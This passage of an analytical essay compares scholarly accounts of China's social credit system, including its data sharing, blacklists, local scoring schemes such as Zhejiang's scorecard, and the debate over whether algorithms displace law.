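Szwajnoch concludes that the system adds little to the state's control over people, since agencies would collect and use most of the data without it. Beijing has also banned punishing individuals for low scores. Measures that could bring harsher punishment for breaking censorship rules were either not operating or not clearly part of social credit. In the dissertation, Szwajnoch attributes much of this to bureaucratic self-interest, as both central ministries and local offices used the social credit label for aims they already had. Tsai, Wang and Lin describe something similar in *Hobbling Big Brother*. Officials in a place they call City Z chose the easier and politically safer goals, and found it less risky to promote integrity among businesses than among the general public.

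Szwajnoch did no fieldwork in China, and official documents may not reveal data that offices share informally. But Cheung and Chen also relied on documents. Their description of the national platform draws on a chapter in an annual report by a credit data institute in Xiamen. That chapter is better evidence of what the platform was built to do than of how often officials use it. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the German think tank MERICS, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) also found that problems with data sharing were holding the system back, although they describe a move "towards integration" in their subtitle.

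The blacklists are unified enough to work across the country because an agency needs little more than an identity number to apply them. To build a full profile of each citizen, agencies would have to share far more data, in forms that others could use, and Szwajnoch's evidence suggests that they still don't. Cheung and Chen's first condition therefore looks unmet.

That could change. *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching*, a June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, attributes the crudeness of Chinese social scoring largely to the difficulty of analysing data on a whole population, and argues that AI could soon remove that difficulty. Better analysis would help with records that are already in one place, but it would help less with ministries that have their own priorities and incompatible files.

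### Does code displace law?

Cheung and Chen feared that the system would gradually erode the legal principles of rationality and proportionality. The legal scholar Michelle Miao addresses a related question in an April 2026 summary of a paper on Chinese government by algorithm, *Rule by Algorithm*. Miao argues that algorithms supplement law in routine matters and bypass it in politically sensitive ones. Algorithms have not replaced law, but law matters less wherever officials can get the same result without legal procedures.

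Miao's two examples are social credit and the pandemic health codes, and the health codes make the better case. A colour on a phone screen determined whether someone could take public transport or enter a hospital, and that person could not see how the algorithm had chosen it. There was also no decision by a court or police officer to appeal against. The court blacklist works differently, since it starts with a court ruling and a judge decides whom to list. Zuo accordingly argues that code complements law and depends on continuing human judgment, which seems right for the blacklist even if that judgment is sometimes poor.

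The health codes came closer to a data state than anything in the social credit system, and did so quickly, without the three functions merging. This makes Cheung and Chen's general fear more plausible, but casts some doubt on their view that a data state would most likely come through social credit.

Cheung has kept writing about technology for the public. HKU Law lists seven columns she wrote for the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao between November 2023 and October 2024, on subjects that include self-driving cars. None has "social credit" in its title. The closest is "AI 馴民", roughly "AI Tames the People", from April 2024, but that title could refer to many things. The list includes no later study of the system, so the 2021 article remains the fullest statement of her views, and its evidence stops before most of the recent reforms.

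## Where do Daum, Creemers and Ahmed agree with Cheung, and where do they differ?

By 2021 Cheung and Chen agreed with Jeremy Daum, Rogier Creemers and Shazeda Ahmed that China did not give each citizen one national score. They differed from Daum and Creemers over whether the system merely enforces existing law, and over how much worse it could become. Ahmed worried mainly about what private companies might pass on to the state.

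Daum is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and the founder of China Law Translate, a website of translated Chinese laws. After the 2018 interview in which he explained that there was no score, he wrote *Untrustworthy* (2019), a reply to the researcher Wessel Reijers, and *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (2021).

Creemers titled his 2018 paper on the system "An Evolving Practice of Control". In *Social Credit And Digital Governance* (2020), a report for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, he called the reality "far more prosaic" than the frightening press accounts. He wrote about the system again with Haiqing Yu in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, the introduction to their 2025 book.

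Ahmed was a doctoral student at Berkeley when she gave the interview in China Digital Times' *China's Social Credit System* (2017). That year MERICS published "Central Planning, Local Experiments", which she wrote with Mareike Ohlberg and Bertram Lang.

Cheung and Chen's 2021 article cites Creemers's 2018 paper for the public resistance in Suining and the MERICS paper for officials' uneven implementation of the system. Its reference list doesn't include Daum. Daum's reply to Reijers doesn't mention Cheung and Chen, and Yongxi Chen's essay for the same online symposium, *A Déjà Vu*, doesn't take up Daum's argument. Readers therefore have to infer the disagreement from separate texts.

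| Question | Cheung and Chen (2021) | Daum (2018–2021) | Creemers (2020) | Ahmed (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one score? | No, but some cities score a citizen's "whole being" | No, and local scores matter little | Not for individuals nationally, though some localities have scores | Not yet, only separate city and company pilots |
| How technical is it? | Shared databases and automatic matching, with little big data analysis | Government records in spreadsheets | Low-tech, and sometimes on paper | Sesame Credit uses secret algorithms |
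| Law enforcement or moral control? | Both, by standards the state sets | Mostly law enforcement, plus moral education | Mostly law enforcement | Monitors adherence to laws and norms, and may encourage spending |
| What is the main harm? | Lost autonomy and disproportionate punishment | Perhaps the unjust laws behind the enforcement | Blacklisting without notice or appeal | Companies passing on personal data |
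| Where is it heading? | Possibly towards a data state | Towards clearer legal limits | Towards centralisation, with a low risk of automated repression | Unclear, but other countries may copy it |

### Spreadsheets and cameras

Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!* lists three errors for which Daum blames Western media: that the system focuses on individuals, is connected to Chinese surveillance, and relies on the latest big data technology. He answers that the legislation is mostly about companies, that the records existed before the system did, and that officials are supposed to pool them in ordinary spreadsheets.

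Creemers's description is similar. A 2016 national catalogue listed about 400 kinds of information, about 80% of which concerned businesses. Some entries were very minor, such as the Ministry of Culture's records of overdue library books. He writes that in many places local officials compiled the information by hand, on paper.

Cheung and Chen could accept nearly all of this, since they too found that the system made little use of big data. But their complaint about semi-automated punishment doesn't depend on advanced technology, because a list and an identity number are enough to keep somebody off a train. Pointing out that the system is technically simple is therefore a good answer to the Western image, but it does little to address their complaint.

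Daum's point about surveillance is weaker. He saw no sign that government bodies were pooling surveillance data for social credit. But Creemers reports that Shenzhen used facial recognition cameras to catch jaywalkers and punished them after five offences, and Cheung and Chen found cities linking credit records to neighbourhood policing. These are local cases, and Daum may have been thinking of national policy. Creemers more usefully distinguishes surveillance, which collects new information, from social credit, which joins up information the government already holds, and notes that the two sometimes overlap.

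### Does the system extend the law or compete with it?

In October 2021 Daum called social credit "an extension of the law rather than an independent rule-making authority". Two months later Cheung and Chen described nearly the opposite, a body of rules separate from the legal system, in which officials set the standards, enforce them and hear the few objections that citizens are allowed to raise.

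Creemers agrees with Daum on this point. He writes that blacklists make the consequences of breaking a rule more severe but create no new offences, and that nobody is listed without an earlier decision by a court or an agency.

Daum and Creemers disagree with Cheung and Chen partly because they focus on different stages. Daum and Creemers look mainly at the offences, nearly all of which were already illegal, while Cheung and Chen look at the further penalties imposed afterwards by agencies with no authority over the offence. Daum's view is compatible with this, because he accepts that the system includes new enforcement mechanisms.

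Cheung and Chen's best evidence that the concept reaches beyond law is in a footnote. In 2018 the national standard for credit vocabulary redefined credit as the willingness and ability to keep promises. These promises include contracts and legal duties, but also duties that society reasonably expects of people, even if no law spells them out. The standard carries no penalties, but it shows that officials wanted a concept wider than obedience to law. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, also reports that official documents describe the systems as extending oversight to places "where legal tools fall short".

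They also disagree about morality. Daum treats moral education as a separate part of the system, with its own goals and methods. In the symposium, Chen argued that the state was replacing the ethics professions and communities had developed for themselves with its own standards. He compared this to Legalism, the ancient Chinese doctrine of governing through strict rules and harsh penalties. He counted 38 inter-ministerial memoranda on joint punishment and only five on joint rewards. These counts are better evidence of harshness than of a change in ethics, and most of those punishments were for breaking the law. Still, Daum's separation doesn't really answer Chen, because a state can teach morality while also taking over how it is defined.

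Creemers's later work is harder to place. Yu and Creemers write that local attempts to build social credit into everyday life failed, often after public protest, and that the system is now mostly a compliance tool. Daum could have written that. But they also discuss it as "social sorting", the sociologist David Lyon's term for classifying people through surveillance, and say that it uses big data to do this. They even write that the system is best known for scoring, with "low-scoring" people ending up on blacklists. In 2020 Creemers had said there was no straightforward connection between scores and blacklists. (The words "best known for" make it hard to tell whether he and Yu now believe in one.)

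### The "whole being" of a citizen

The sharpest difference is over local scoring programmes. It begins with *How to Make 'the Perfect' Citizen*, in which Reijers defines a social credit system as one that tracks people's behaviour, scores them, and rewards or punishes them accordingly. He thinks such a system is unusual because it scores people as citizens, whereas a taxi app rates them as passengers and penalty points rate them as drivers. He writes that a social credit score has an "integral character" because it links unrelated things, such as jaywalking and access to train tickets.

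Daum replied in June 2019 that these criteria were not closely based on Chinese law and did not reflect practice. No high-level document mentioned a social credit score. A few dozen regions had scoring programmes, but residents lost points for breaking legal obligations, and the results mattered so little that most citizens didn't know the programmes existed. He pointed out that a drunk driver has more to fear from the criminal penalty than from a lower score.

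Daum was arguing with scholars as well as journalists. In the same symposium, which became Orgad and Reijers's *A Dystopian Future* (2019), Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor wrote that the Chinese system provided a single score covering all aspects of personality.

Cheung and Chen's 2021 sentence is very close to Reijers's. They use the same two contrasts, traffic penalty points and ride-hailing scores, and write that some city programmes measure "the integral character or whole being of an individual as a citizen". They give no source for the sentence, though elsewhere they cite Orgad and Reijers's *How to Make the Perfect Citizen* (2020) for the term "cybernetic citizenship". The wording may come from the symposium, or it may have been common among people working on the subject.

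Either way, the phrase's meaning changed. Reijers called the *score* integral because it joins unrelated activities, whereas Cheung and Chen make the much bigger claim that the score measures the integral character of the *person*.

Only part of Daum's reply applies to them. His point about national documents applies to their 2017 article, which describes scores for every citizen, but not to their sentence about some cities. His point about deductions does apply to that sentence. If people lose points only for breaking the law, the city is keeping a tally of offences rather than measuring a whole being.

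Cheung and Chen could begin by quoting Daum's 2018 interview with China Law & Policy, in which he said that a few local pilots seemed to produce a sort of "citizenship score", meant to show how good a person was, and that some were "holistic". They counted charity and volunteering, which the law does not require. In his 2019 reply, Daum explains how people lose points but not how they gain them.

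They could also challenge what Daum says about deductions. Yulin counted breaches of professional ethics, and Creemers reports that Zhejiang planned to punish "malicious, frequent job-hoppers", who had broken no law. Rongcheng's catalogue, which listed 150 ways to gain credit and 570 to lose it, helps them less. Creemers's examples include losing 10 points for abusing one's dog, 20 for gambling, 50 for not paying the fine for an unauthorised birth and 100 for burying someone in an oversized grave. Most of these concern official rules, as Daum would expect.

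The best test is a scorecard from Zhejiang, which Creemers reproduces. An individual could get up to 1,000 points:

- 400 for obeying the law and official discipline
- 180 for economic activity, meaning court judgments about loans and unpaid utility bills
- 150 for "identity", which turns out to mean infractions at work and lost professional qualifications
- 150 for keeping agreements, mostly by paying tax
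- 120 for "social morality", a third of it for public welfare and philanthropy

This scorecard adds up a person's taxes, bills, court record and charity, so it is integral in Reijers's sense. But it covers far less than a "whole being", and "whole file" would have been more accurate. It includes nothing about friendships or opinions, and someone who never gave to charity or won an award could still score 880. Daum is right that this isn't a holistic assessment of a person, and Cheung and Chen are right that a government was combining very different things into one number.

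Daum said in 2018 that a bad score had no consequences in any of the point systems he had studied, but the same Zhejiang scheme provided for several. People in the lower ranks could have their welfare payments suspended, be barred from public employment or be blacklisted. Blacklisting people for their rank is also hard to reconcile with Creemers's statement that every blacklisting follows an earlier official decision. However, the province was still developing the scheme in 2020, and the central government has since banned punishing individuals for low scores. Cheung and Chen themselves thought such penalties were rare.

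Cheung and Chen's main point doesn't depend on the scores. Daum explains that a company blacklisted for selling tainted food may have trouble when it applies to run a securities trading business. In Cheung and Chen's example, a spouse who lied to the marriage registry lost a customs privilege. In both cases a judgment about trustworthiness in one field affects a person or company in an unrelated one without a score, and this is a large part of what Cheung and Chen mean by judging conduct out of context. Daum describes the practice accurately and doesn't defend it.

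### What companies tell the state

In February 2017 Ahmed was already tired of comparisons with *1984*. She told China Digital Times that comparisons with "Nosedive" wrongly assumed that everyone in China already had a score and lived by it. She described two kinds of pilot, one run by eight companies with official permission and the other by more than thirty cities. She thus counted Sesame Credit as part of the social credit experiment, whereas Cheung and Chen, in an article of the same year, were more careful and distinguished it from the state's system.

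Ahmed suspected that Sesame scores were really about consumerism. Users claimed that shopping more through the payment app Alipay raised their scores, and China was a country of savers. She worried most about where the data went next, whether to other companies or to the state. She had no hard evidence that anyone had lost access to mobile finance for protesting, though she thought it would be easy to arrange.

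Creemers stated flatly in 2020 that the state's system does not collect or use commercial data. Cheung and Chen contradict him, reporting that the NDRC had signed agreements with several companies under which the companies would contribute their clients' credit data to the national public credit database. Their source is a 2017 article on the government's Credit China website.

An agreement doesn't prove that any data was shared. Creemers notes that Alibaba's affiliate Ant and its rival Tencent refused to share their data with Baihang, even though each owned 8% of it. So his denial seems too broad, but Cheung and Chen's evidence is too weak to show that customer data regularly flowed to the state. Nobody disputes that data flows from the state to companies. Ahmed had read that the Supreme People's Court shared its list with Alipay to stop debtors from buying luxuries, and Creemers says shopping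 platforms such as Alibaba block expensive purchases by people on government blacklists.

### What Daum and Creemers concede about blacklists

Neither Daum nor Creemers thinks the blacklists are harmless. Daum calls joint punishment the "more controversial" part of the process and illustrates it with the no-fly list. Some people are on it for misbehaving at an airport, which is ordinary enough, but others have been fined over securities violations, and the flight ban is used to put pressure on them. He also notes that Chinese lawyers were still arguing about whether the courts' travel restrictions were legal, how far they should go and how long they should last.

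Daum was more worried about the authorities' power to hold a company's controllers, and even its main shareholders, responsible for what the company does. Cheung and Chen leave this out because they write only about citizens as individuals. Daum called it one of the most invasive parts of the plans and said it could be "really risky for individual rights", though he suspected that most Americans would quite like it.

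Daum and Creemers give different impressions of blacklist procedure. Daum said in 2018 that most blacklist rules require officials to warn people before listing them, and that people could appeal, though he admitted that readers might not trust the appeal process. Two years later Creemers reported frequent complaints from people who had received no notice, could find no way to appeal and had no clear instructions for getting off the list. NDRC officials had admitted that the process needed improvement. Both accounts can be true if officials ignored their own rules, and Creemers's is the better guide to what being blacklisted was like.

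Better procedure would deal with most of Creemers's objections but would not satisfy Cheung and Chen, who also object to the severity of the punishments. For example, a debtor who gets proper notice and a fair hearing can still have a child turned away from a private school.

### How worried should people be about the future?

Creemers expected a national law to curb local excesses and centralise the system. He welcomed the curbs but thought centralisation revived the fear of totalitarian control, especially if social credit merged with surveillance, and he called such fears "legitimate". He thought a draft would appear by early 2021, but it did not appear until November 2022. Daum told MIT Technology Review, in Zeyi Yang's *China just announced a new social credit law* (2022), that the draft was no "major sea change".

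Creemers still put the risk of an automated engine of repression at "low", because the Party needs people to show some initiative if the economy is to grow, and it likes control too much to hand its decisions to an algorithm. He also doubted the state's competence. In another paper, *Disrupting the Chinese state*, he wrote that the state's old problems would probably reappear in its digital systems.

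Cheung and Chen could accept Creemers's reassurance about algorithms taking over from the Party and still be just as worried. In the data state they fear, officials remain in charge and set the standards.

Daum objects to gloomy forecasts for a different reason. He worries that exaggerated accounts of China make anything milder look acceptable at home and draw attention away from real abuses, such as those in Xinjiang. Cheung and Chen also write partly for readers in democracies, and they present China as a warning. By Daum's standard, that warning is useful only if it is accurate, and their 2021 article is much more accurate than their first.

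The pandemic health codes were separate from social credit, but one case of their misuse bears on Creemers's argument about control. Yu and Creemers describe a scandal in Henan Province, where somebody tampered with the data behind certain people's codes to stop them from gathering to protest. The algorithm gave officials a quiet way to keep people at home, rather than taking power away from them. The local officials blamed for the scandal were demoted or given demerits instead of facing criminal charges.
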